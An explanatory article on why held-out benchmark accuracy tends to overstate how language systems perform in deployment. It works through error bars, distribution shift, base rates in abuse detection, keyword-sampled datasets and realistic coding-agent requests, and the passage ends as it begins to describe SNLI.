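# Why Held-Out Benchmark Accuracy Can Overstate How Well Language Systems Perform in Deployment

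## What a held-out score measures and what a deployment needs

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers a language system gives on test items that its developers set aside from a dataset and did not use for training. A benchmark is a fixed set of such items with a scoring rule, which lets many teams compare their systems. Held-out accuracy has been a standard way to judge software that classifies text, answers questions or translates for about forty years. Buyers also use benchmark scores to predict how well a system will serve its users, and these predictions tend to be too high. The 2020 paper that introduced CheckList, a method of behavioural testing, starts from the premise that held-out accuracy often overestimates performance.

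Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Researchers had promised the agency machine translation and object recognition within months or a few years, and had come nowhere near it. In the 1980s DARPA turned to the Common Task Framework, in which organisers publish training data for one concrete problem and score every entrant on data none of them has seen.

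### Splitting the data

A developer starts with a collection of labelled examples. For language tasks, many of these come from crowdsourcing, which means paying many online workers small sums to write examples, label them, or both. The developer shuffles the collection and splits it into three parts, using the training set to adjust the system's parameters and the validation set to choose among candidate versions. A textbook from the open publisher Runestone Academy describes a team that trains several kinds of model, compares their errors on the validation set and keeps the best. The chosen model did best partly by luck on those particular examples, so its validation score is a little too high. The developer therefore leaves the test set unused until the choice is final, then publishes the model's accuracy on it.

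Written out, held-out accuracy on n test items is

A = (1/n) Σ s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its reference label, f(xᵢ) the system's answer, and s the scoring rule, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The quantity that A estimates is the average of s over the whole distribution the items came from, as if one could go on drawing items for ever. Freiesleben and Zezulka state the conditions under which the estimate is valid. The test items must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one and the same distribution. And there must be enough of them. When all this holds, A is a survey result like any other and needs no theory of language to back it up.

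A held-out score estimates accuracy on items produced by the same process as the dataset. Suppose the dataset consists of film reviews from one website in one year, labelled by workers under one set of instructions. Accuracy on the held-out reviews is good evidence of accuracy on other reviews from that site and year, labelled under those instructions. A claim about product reviews, or about reviews of next year's films, needs an extra assumption for which the score provides no evidence.

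For current models, it is hard to check even whether the test data is independent of the training data. Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that models now train on huge crawls of the web, so an evaluator neither knows nor controls what a model has been trained on. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that current scores reflect a mixture of memorised questions and answers, real generalisation within the training distribution, and reliance on surface patterns.

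### How far chance can move the score

Each test item is scored right or wrong, so if the true accuracy is p, an item's score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent items has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of the latter is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 92% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or 0.86 percentage points, so the interval is 92% plus or minus 1.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. With 100 items, the same formula gives plus or minus 5.3 points, but this understates the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that with fewer than a few hundred items, error bars calculated this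 way are usually much too narrow.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage fails them together. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a true standard error of 1.34 points where the simple formula gave 0.44. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on school mathematics problems written as variants of templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time. A rough correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per source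 and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. If the 1,000 items above consisted of five questions on each of 200 passages, and ρ were 0.3, the margin would grow from 1.7 to 2.5 points.

The appropriate error bar depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, tests of 22 models showed that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy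 covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. Adding more of them reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for any difference between the benchmark questions and those in deployment.

### What a deployment needs

A deployed system's target distribution is the set of inputs it will receive, weighted by how often each occurs. Deployed performance is how often the system succeeds on that distribution by its users' standard. This is the expected value of u(f(X), X), where X is drawn from the target distribution and u is 1 when the user would call the result a success and 0 otherwise. Both the distribution and the scoring rule differ from those used to compute A.

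Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or labels of the test set and those of the target distribution. The inputs may change, such as when customers write longer messages than the crowdworkers did, or write from phones and in two languages at once. The base rates, meaning the share of inputs that belong to each class, may also change. For example, half the messages in a test set may be complaints, compared with one in fifty in the real inbox, even if the complaints read the same in both. Or the labelling standard may change, so that the same message deserves a different label. For example, the annotators may have called a sarcastic thank-you positive when the support desk does not. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) treats this last form, a changed relation between input and label, as the difficult one, and cites earlier work that found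 it to be the main cause of lost performance across many real cases.

A developer can reweight old data to match the new mix of inputs if only the mix of familiar inputs has changed. But if the right answer to the same input has changed, the old labels are of little use and someone has to collect new ones.

A random split conceals all of these differences, and most of the case against relying on held-out accuracy follows from that. Because the data are shuffled before they are split, the test set has the same peculiarities as the training set, and a system that exploits them scores higher on both. In one collection of chest X-rays, for example, most training images of a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, which is the treatment for it. Classifiers learned to look for the drain, did well on the test set and failed on new, untreated patients. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues,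 2021), which collects this and many similar cases, reports that performance fell by over 20% when researchers filtered out the images with drains and tested only on the clinically relevant ones.

Test sets are also narrow, even when their makers present them as broad. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, examined GLUE, a set of English tasks that its creators offered in 2018 as a measure of general language understanding. The creators gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed the list largely by practical criteria such as licences, file formats and whether existing systems still had room to improve. None of the chosen tasks tested pragmatics, the way meaning depends on situation. Raji and colleagues do not object to all benchmarks. They point out that the Common Task Framework began with tightly scoped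 jobs such as speech recognition, where one can compare the test with the job, whereas "language understanding" names no job to compare it with. Making the test larger does not solve this problem. As Raji and colleagues wrote in a 2020 workshop version, "a large closed problem is not an open problem". GLUE is no longer used to test leading systems, but benchmark makers continued to choose material because it was convenient. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024, in which 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling.

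An average score can also hide poor performance on one kind of input. A system that scores 92% overall might be 94% accurate on 95% of the test inputs and 54% accurate on the other 5%. If one group of users sends mostly the kind of input in that 5%, the system will fail them nearly half the time.

### A gap of 17 points, taken apart

An invented case shows how these causes combine. A company wants a language model to answer customer emails. It tests the model on a benchmark of 1,000 such emails, which counts a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer to the customer's main request. The model scores 92%. An audit finds that 300 of the items were in the model's training data. The model got 297 of those right, and 623 of the other 700, which is 89%. The company then collects real emails and scores the model's replies by the same rule, and the model gets 81%. Finally, the company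 asks customers, who count a reply as a success only if it settles everything they asked about, and the model succeeds 75% of the time.

Of the 17-point gap, 3 points are due to items in the model's training data, 8 to the change of inputs and 6 to the change of scoring rule. The table shows where the 8 and the 6 come from.

| | Share of benchmark items not in training | Share of real emails | Right by the benchmark's rule | Right by the users' standard |
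|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails with one request | 90% | 70% | 93% | 93% |
| Emails with several requests | 10% | 30% | 53% | 33% |
| Average, benchmark mix | | | 89% | 87% |
| Average, real mix | | | 81% | 75% |

Suppose the model has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test set without doing the task. In this case, it answers whichever request comes first. The shortcut is harmless on emails with one request. On emails with several, the first request is the main one only about half the time, and accuracy is 40 points lower. Such emails make up 10% of the benchmark, where they lower overall accuracy by 4 points, and 30% of the real inbox, where they lower it by 12. The difference is the same 8 points already attributed to changed inputs, so listing shortcuts as a separate loss would count it twice. The shortcut is why the change in inputs lowers accuracy, and a model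 without it could have lost little on the same new emails.

The sizes of the terms depend on the order of the steps. If the company had applied the users' standard to the benchmark emails before turning to real ones, the score would have gone from 89% to 87%, because few benchmark emails contain several requests, and then from 87% to 75%. The scoring rule would account for 2 points and the inputs for 12. Neither order is wrong. The results differ because the stricter standard lowers the score only on emails with several requests, which are more common among the real emails. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) fixes the order, with inputs before outcomes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages over all possible orders, using the Shapley value from game theory, which here gives 10 points to the inputs and 4 to the scoring rule. A fixed and stated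 order is usually enough for a purchasing decision, as long as nobody compares the 8 points for inputs from an audit that used one order with the 12 from an audit that used the other.

Any of the terms can be negative. A filter that catches 80% of abusive messages and passes 98% of harmless ones has an accuracy of 89% on a test set that is half abusive. In a forum where one message in ten is abusive, its accuracy rises to 96% because harmless messages, which it classifies more accurately, are more common. Users may also accept answers that an exact-match rule would mark wrong, and a benchmark built to be hard may well understate performance on everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues likewise stress that some shifts raise performance. A small total gap is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark resembles the deployment, since a large loss and a large gain may have cancelled out.

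Reweighting a benchmark's items also cannot reveal a weakness on inputs the benchmark lacks. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines a model that predicts employment from census data. The model was trained on West Virginia, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The paper divides such a drop into three parts: the change from the training inputs to the inputs common to both places, the change in the relation between input and outcome on those common inputs, and the change from the common inputs to all inputs in the new place. The second part can be measured only where the two sets of inputs overlap. In the email case, a benchmark with no multi-request emails would have shown 93%, and no reweighting of its items could have revealed the weakness.

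Every term also has sampling error. If the company scores 400 real emails, the 81% has a margin of 3.8 points and the 8-point loss a margin of about 4.5, so the true loss may be anywhere from 3.5 to 12.5 points. The estimate of 6 points for the scoring rule is more precise because both rules are applied to the same replies. If, out of every 100 replies, customers reject 9 that the benchmark's rule accepts and accept 3 that it rejects, the margin on the difference is 3.3 points. With two separate samples of 400, it would be 5.7. The estimate of 3 points for items from the training data assumes that those 300 emails were otherwise as hard as the other 700, and a larger sample would not remove the need for that assumption.

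### Where the repair has to happen

Liao and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of failed evaluations from 107 survey papers across machine learning. It distinguishes a learning problem, which is one dataset with one metric, from a task, which is the abstract thing people care about, such as answering customers. Failures of internal validity arise within the learning problem, while failures of external validity arise between the learning problem and the task. In the example, the 3 points are an internal failure, which they call contaminated data. The other two losses are external, with 8 points from dataset misalignment and 6 from metrics misalignment.

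An internal failure makes a score wrong even as a measure of performance on the benchmark, and can be corrected by fixing the test. In an external failure, the score is correct but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, so cleaning the test data doesn't help. Internal failures can be large. In CIFAR-100, a set of small images, one test image in ten had a duplicate in the training set, and removing the duplicates cut performance by up to 14% in relative terms. Choosing models by their scores on a reused test set can also cause an internal failure, but this proved less of a problem than theory suggested. Researchers had reused popular test sets this way for a decade, and the studies that Liao and colleagues cite found little or no resulting inflation on a range of benchmarks, most of them classification tasks. However, those studies predate models trained on the web.

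*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) explains that few published evaluations go beyond the learning problem because most researchers want to know whether one learning method beats another. The paper calls this aim learner-centric. An application-centric evaluation is meant to show what will happen when a particular model is used in a particular setting. Of 195 papers from language and vision conferences between 2017 and 2021, 175 tested on data drawn in the same way as the training data, and 26 gave error bars of any kind. For the 97 papers from ACL, the main conference on language processing, the counts were 78 and 10.

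The habit is defensible for the learner-centric purpose. Hardt observes that model rankings carried over remarkably well from one image dataset to another, even when the accuracies did not, but that this stability does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now used for language models. Even a stable ranking shows only which model is better, and a company with an inbox also needs to know whether the model is good enough. This remains a concern for recent systems. In 2026, researchers at Princeton University commented on a NIST draft after more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. They pointed to a growing number of field reports in which AI agents did worse in deployment than on benchmarks, and called their own findings preliminary.

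Hutchinson and colleagues also list the assumptions people make, often without realizing it, when they treat test accuracy as fitness for use. The first is that only consequences matter, which ignores how the developer obtained the data. The second is that the setting consists only of inputs and correct answers, which ignores the staff who correct the system's mistakes. The third is that the evaluator can discard the input once the system has answered, which rules out breaking down results by kind of input or user. The remaining assumptions are that benefits and harms can be reduced to numbers and added up across people, that all errors are equally bad, and that accuracy on the test data is close to accuracy in use.

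Measuring deployed performance removes the last of these assumptions, and a well-chosen users' standard can relax the one about errors. The others remain because deployed performance is still a single average. Among the 25 failures in every 100 emails, a reply that leaves a question open counts the same as one that promises a refund the company does not owe. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on the same problem, who notes that 80% accuracy may be enough for telling irises apart, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat will want 99% or more.

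## Checking how the test inputs were chosen

To judge how closely a benchmark's inputs resemble a planned deployment, an auditor needs to know which population they came from, what filter selected them and how many belong to each class. The dataset's documentation is the place to start. For example, when the question-and-answer site Quora published a large set of question pairs in 2017 to help researchers build software that detects duplicates, it warned in the release note that the questions did not represent those people ask on the site. The pairs still became one of the tasks in the GLUE benchmark.

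### Class balance and base rates

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (its false-positive rate). On a test set of 10,000 posts, half of them abusive, it flags 4,500 abusive posts and 250 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, is 4,500 / 4,750, or 94.7%. Its accuracy is 92.5%.

On a forum where 1% of posts are abusive, the same classifier would catch 90 of the 100 abusive posts in a sample of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Its precision would be 90 / 585, or 15.4%. Its accuracy would rise to about 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

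With base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate q, the general formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + q(1 − π))

This is easier to see in odds. The odds that a flagged post is abusive equal r/q multiplied by π/(1 − π). The first factor, here 18, describes the classifier, and the second describes the forum. Moving from the balanced test to the forum leaves the first factor at 18 and cuts the second from 1 to 1/99.

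| Share of posts that are abusive | Precision | Accuracy | Harmless posts flagged for each abusive post caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 92.5% | 0.06 |
| 20% | 81.8% | 94.0% | 0.2 |
| 8% | 61.0% | 94.6% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 95.0% | 5.5 |
| 0.29% | 5.0% | 95.0% | 19 |

Real base rates are towards the bottom of this table, while test sets are towards the top. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, cite estimates of 0.1% to 3% for random collections of tweets, and of 0.001% to 8% across platforms. Chapagain et al. (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, use MetaHate, which merges 36 earlier datasets and has 20.64% of its comments labelled "hate". One of the datasets in *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, is 83.2% "hateful" because the researchers merged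 hate speech with merely offensive language.

A buyer should therefore ask for recall and the false-positive rate separately, because neither can be worked out from an accuracy figure alone. The buyer can then combine them with the base rate of their own inbox. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has the same drawback as accuracy. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained one classifier on equal numbers of toxic and normal comments and another on ten normal comments for every toxic one. The second missed more abuse but wrongly flagged fewer normal tweets, a difference that matters to a moderation team. Yet the two classifiers' F1 scores, averaged over the two classes, were nearly the same, at 0.896 and 0.899.

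Estimating the false-positive rate also takes far more harmless test items than most people expect. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n harmless posts, the 95% upper limit on its true false-positive rate is about 3/n, so with 1,000 posts the rate could still be 0.3%. On a platform where 0.29% of posts are abusive, and with recall still at 90%, that rate would make more than half of the flags wrong.

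The arithmetic above assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on the platform as on the test set. Checking this requires a random sample of real posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew one from all the tweets posted on a single day in September 2022. Annotators labelled 240,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and the team ran publicly available detectors on them. They measured average precision, which summarises how a detector ranks the tweets. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the tweets by the detector's score, takes the precision at each hateful tweet's position, and averages those values over all the hateful tweets. If the only two hateful tweets in a list rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%.

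The detectors' mean average precision was 87.2% on a suite of short behavioural tests, 40% on the usual academic datasets and 9.4% on random samples of one day's tweets. Part of the drop comes from the low base rate, since a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of positives, here 0.7%. But the random samples also contained many more offensive tweets that attack no group, which the detectors confused with hateful ones. These tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each.

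Those detectors are now old, but a later audit from the same group included a more recent model. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found that 0.29% of 540,000 labelled tweets from the same day were hateful under Twitter's own policy. HateDay also counted attacks on political groups, which probably explains part of the difference from 0.7%. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded, caught most of the hateful tweets only at very low precision, and no threshold gave any of the other classifiers both high precision and high recall. Newer models may do better, though human annotators agree only moderately on what counts as hateful.

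Such a classifier can still be useful despite its low precision. On average, half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of the best models' rankings. A moderator who read down to that point would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. Whether that is good enough depends on whether moderators review the flagged tweets or the system deletes them automatically.

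### When the negatives are the wrong kind

Quora's pairs are a more extreme case. The company's first sample had too many true duplicates, so it added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. A duplicate-detection system has to compare each new question with every earlier one, and almost all of those pairs are unrelated.

Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, measured how this affects scores. They trained four leading models of the time, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on the original pairs. On held-out pairs of the same kind, the models were 79.6% to 84.4% accurate. They then paired every test question with every other one, which gave 8.5 billion pairs, of which 43,413, or about one in 190,000, were duplicates. Average precision over all pairs was 2.4% for the best model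 and 1.4% for the worst.

At a threshold where it found 20% of the duplicates, the best model had a precision of 3.5%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 pairs in every million and that its accuracy over all pairs was above 99.99%. Duplicates are so rare that, even at this low error rate, false matches far outnumbered real ones. An average precision of 2.4% is thousands of times better than chance, but it is still too low for a site to merge questions automatically.

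The models wrongly matched even unrelated questions, which one might expect to be easy to tell apart. They paired a question about seasonal affective disorder with one about puberty, and a question about life in the year 10,000 with one about Indian banknotes. The non-duplicate pairs in their training data were all closely related questions, so the models had never needed to learn that questions about different things are not duplicates. The held-out set also lacked unrelated pairs, so accuracy on it did not reveal the problem.

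Because 8.5 billion pairs are too many to label by hand, Mussmann and colleagues labeled them by rule: two questions counted as duplicates if the original labels linked them, directly or through a chain of other questions, and all other pairs counted as non-duplicates. This rule must have mislabeled some real duplicates. To see how much this mattered, the researchers took the best model on their development data, which had a precision of 8.2% at 20% recall, and read 100 of its apparent false positives. The model was wrong on 72% of the 50 pairs with similar wording and 92% of the other 50. Correcting for the mislabeled pairs raised the estimated precision only to 9.5%, so mislabeling explained little of the model's poor result.

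If a model makes one false alarm per million pairs, a random sample of a million pairs has a 37% chance of containing none, and an auditor relying on that sample would then report a false-positive rate of zero. To avoid this, the team counted every error among millions of similar-looking pairs, where most errors should occur, and used a random sample only for the rest. The same approach works for any rare class.

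To repair the training data, the researchers used active learning, in which the model's predictions help determine what people label next. They trained a model, found the pairs with the least certain predictions, added the labels of those pairs and trained again, for ten rounds and 232,100 labels in all. They simulated the labelling with the filled-in labels. Searching all 38 billion training pairs for uncertain ones would take too long, so they used a version of BERT that turns each question into a vector separately, which lets a program find close pairs quickly. Average precision reached 32.5%.

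The paper's abstract compares this 32.5% with the earlier 2.4%, but both the model and the training data had changed. The new version of BERT already scored 15.4% when trained on Quora's original pairs, so the new design added 13 points and the better data added 17. With the older design, the actively collected data raised the score only from 2.4% to 8.9%. On a second task, matching questions with Wikipedia sentences that answer them, the new design scored only 2.2% when trained on the original data and 20.1% after active learning.

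The rule for filling in labels also penalised the better model more. The researchers read 50 of its supposed false alarms among similar-looking pairs and found that only 32% were real errors. The rest were duplicates that the original labels had missed. This raised the model's estimated precision at 20% recall from 55.1% to 79.3%. An audit with incomplete labels may therefore greatly underestimate a good system's performance even if it is roughly right about a bad one.

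These models are from 2018 and 2019, so 2.4% is not a forecast for current ones. But a buyer still can't tell from a score on hard, hand-picked negatives how often a system will go wrong on easy ones, and nearly all the negatives in a search over millions of documents are easy.

### Posts gathered by keyword

Dataset makers filter posts because hateful ones are rare. At a base rate of 0.29%, annotators who read 20,000 random posts will find about 58 hateful ones. Searching for words or topics that tend to attract abuse takes much less reading, but then the topic itself starts to predict the label.

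*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six datasets of abusive posts and found that none was a pure random sample. Researchers built three of them by starting with a nearly random sample and then raising the share of abuse, for example by adding comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked. For the other three, researchers chose the topics themselves. One of these, a set of 16,165 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, was by far the most used dataset in the field at the time of the comparison.

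The score on this dataset was also suspiciously high. Abuse is harder to detect when it contains no abusive words, and fewer than half of the abusive tweets in this dataset contained any. Yet the same simple classifier scored an F1 of 80.5 here, compared with around 70 to 72 on the other two topic-based datasets, where such words were also scarce.

Wiegand and colleagues looked for the words most strongly associated with abuse in the Waseem tweets. "Commentator" ranked first, and "football", "announcer" and "sport" were all in the top ten. The dataset included many remarks about women as football commentators, and these words occurred almost exclusively in tweets labelled abusive. They then trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were, so at most about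 7% of its flags were correct.

Removing 25 such topic words from the data, while still training and testing the classifier on the same collection, lowered F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 words Waseem and Hovy had used as search terms lowered it from 80.5 to 76.3. The researchers regard these losses as a minimum, since they looked for suspect words only among the top 100.

Authorship also predicted the labels. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising those three people's style and favourite subjects. Two other research teams had even added author information to their models and reported improvements, but they had tested on no other dataset.

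Wiegand and colleagues recommend training on one dataset and testing on another as a general check. The table below gives their F1 scores, averaged over the other datasets of each type.

| Trained on | How its makers collected it | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on other near-random datasets | Tested on other topic-based datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia comments) | Near-random | 88.2 | 81.0 | 62.2 |
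| Founta (Twitter) | Near-random | 87.3 | 77.4 | 64.1 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | Near-random | 83.3 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | Topic-based | 71.8 | 53.3 | 57.4 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | Topic-based | 80.5 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | Topic-based | 70.4 | 66.1 | 57.5 |

The Waseem classifier lost 22 points wherever else it was tested, which fits the other evidence against that dataset. The rest of the table is harder to interpret. The Kaggle classifier also dropped to 62.2 on the topic-based datasets, although its training data came from a fairly broad sample, and the Kumar classifier lost only about 4 points on the near-random ones. A low score on another dataset can mean that the training data was narrow, that the new test contains subtler abuse, or that it defines abuse differently. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found a large effect from differing definitions. A classifier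 trained on toxic Wikipedia comments recognised 94% of the tweets labelled "abusive" in the Founta data but only 26% of the sexist and 35% of the racist tweets in Waseem's.

Cross-dataset testing is still relevant. *PersonaHate* (2026) tested four widely used detectors, including OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective, on four benchmarks, and again found that a detector that did well on one benchmark did not necessarily do well on another. The Waseem tweets are among the datasets in the 2025 comparison of 38 models.

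An auditor can do much of this without a second dataset. Listing the words most associated with each label takes minutes, as does counting items per author where the dataset records authors. A third check, grouping the texts by topic, needs no labels. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and sorted the resulting 20 topics by hand. Eleven topics, covering 54% of the comments, were about editing, citing and deleting Wikipedia articles. Normal tweets seldom resemble such comments. When the researchers removed these comments from the training data, the score on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89 and the score on Twitter data rose from 0.89 to 0.90, so including them had improved neither score. Running the same program on a few thousand real inputs from the planned deployment would show which topics in those inputs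 the benchmark lacks.

### Source against sampling strategy

Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets that differed in several ways. The near-random ones came mostly from Wikipedia and Twitter, and the topic-based ones from Twitter, Facebook and elsewhere, so the platform might explain some of what they attributed to the filter. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effects of platform and filter by applying both sampling strategies to the same source. They used two collections, one of Wikipedia comments and one from the news-comment platform Civil Comments. From each, they drew random samples of 20,000 posts and equally large samples of posts containing topic words such as "immigration" or "feminism". They then trained and tested a classifier within each sample.

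| F1 on abusive posts | Random sample | Topic-based sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Switching from random to topic-based sampling lowered precision by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 points on the other source. Switching from Wikipedia to the other source lowered it by 32 points with random samples and 23 points with topic-based ones. The Wikipedia topic sample had a smaller share of abusive posts than the random sample (6% against 9%), but by the formula for precision, this accounts for only about 2 of the 14 points.

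The choice of topic also mattered. When Razo and Kübler restricted the Civil Comments sample to posts that mentioned Trump, F1 rose from 28.9 to 38.9, and they could not explain the rise by the share of posts with openly abusive words. Filters described as "topic-based" can evidently have quite different effects.

None of this makes the Waseem score trustworthy, because Razo and Kübler always tested on the same kind of sample they had trained on. Their experiment measures how hard each sample is and cannot detect a score that is high for the wrong reason. It does show that an auditor who asks only about the filter will miss a larger difference. A moderation tool for a news site needs a test on comments from news sites, however carefully someone sampled the tweets. Such a test may be hard to find. *HatePRISM* (2025) reports that more than half of the hate-speech studies it surveyed used data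 from X, formerly Twitter, while YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and WhatsApp each appeared in fewer than 10%.

### How benchmark makers usually choose

Hate speech is a difficult subject in which positive examples are rare, and researchers in other fields might sample more carefully. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, gives some idea of whether they do. For the review, 29 experts read 445 language-model benchmark papers to examine construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is said to measure.

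Random sampling, in which the makers define a space of possible tasks and draw from it by chance, was used at least partly in 17.1% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 7.0%. Targeted sampling, in which the makers pick items to cover a space they have mapped out, was used at least partly in 55.2%. Criterion sampling, which keeps every item that meets a stated rule, was also used at least partly in 46.2%. These figures overlap because many benchmarks mix methods. Convenience sampling, which takes whatever data is at hand, was the only method in 12.3%, and "another 27.0%" used it in part. That adds up to 39%, but a later passage of the same paper gives the total as 27.0%, and *EvalSafetyGap* repeats that figure. All the percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

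Targeted and criterion sampling are reasonable ways to find out whether a model can do something at all. They can't be used to estimate how often it will succeed in use, because the benchmark's makers decided how many items of each kind to include. Even a random sample represents only the pool of items it was drawn from. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is poor evidence of how well it can do arithmetic on the numbers in a company's accounts.

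Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks consisted of complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the benchmark. Reviewers counted 23 papers that compared their results with results from a more realistic setting. A buyer will therefore usually have to make that comparison alone, by reading a sample of real inputs alongside the benchmark's items.

### Requests as users write them

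Coding agents suit such a comparison because their benchmarks already use real material. The SWE-bench family gives an agent a bug report or feature request from an open-source project on GitHub, along with the code, and runs tests on the agent's change. But developers wrote these reports and requests for other developers on well-run projects.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 of these problem statements with 718 opening requests that real users had typed to coding agents. In 88% of the requests, users only stated the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. The same was true of 7% of the benchmark's statements. Most also explained how to reproduce the fault, which software versions were involved or what should have happened instead. The wording was casual in 87% of the user requests and formal in 94% of the benchmark's statements.

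The researchers then took 381 benchmark tasks and used a language model to rewrite each description the way users write, dropping the information that users tend to leave out. The code and the tests stayed the same. All seven models solved fewer of the rewritten tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3, the weakest, fell from 34.1% to 30.1%. The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points). One model moved from fourth place to second, though it had originally been within about a point of the models it overtook.

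Kim and colleagues rewrote the requests piece by piece, so they could tell which difference lowered the scores. In four of the models, casual wording that kept all the information had no consistent effect. Removing the reproduction steps, software versions and miscellaneous details from bug reports lowered scores by less than 2 points in total. Removing the sentence about what the program should have done lowered them by another 8. An auditor who compared only the length or tone of the two sets of requests would have noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion about why scores fell.

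The 6.4-point loss reflects only one kind of mismatch. The tasks still came from well-known open-source projects, and the users' own tasks may have been easier or harder. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, since an agent given a vague request can make a sensible change that the original tests reject. The study left out the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, which might infer more of what the user wanted. It also didn't let the agents reply. In a real session, an agent could ask what the program should do, and a one-line answer would supply the information whose absence lowered scores the most.

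## Checking who wrote the test items and what clues they left

Many test items exist only because a dataset maker paid someone to write them. The writer produces a false statement or a question to complete an assignment, with dozens more to finish. People working fast fall back on habits, which can create annotation artifacts, patterns in the items that give away the answer. Held-out items contain the same patterns, so a system that has learned them does well on the test set, but real users will not supply the same clues.

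### How SNLI was made

The best-studied case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

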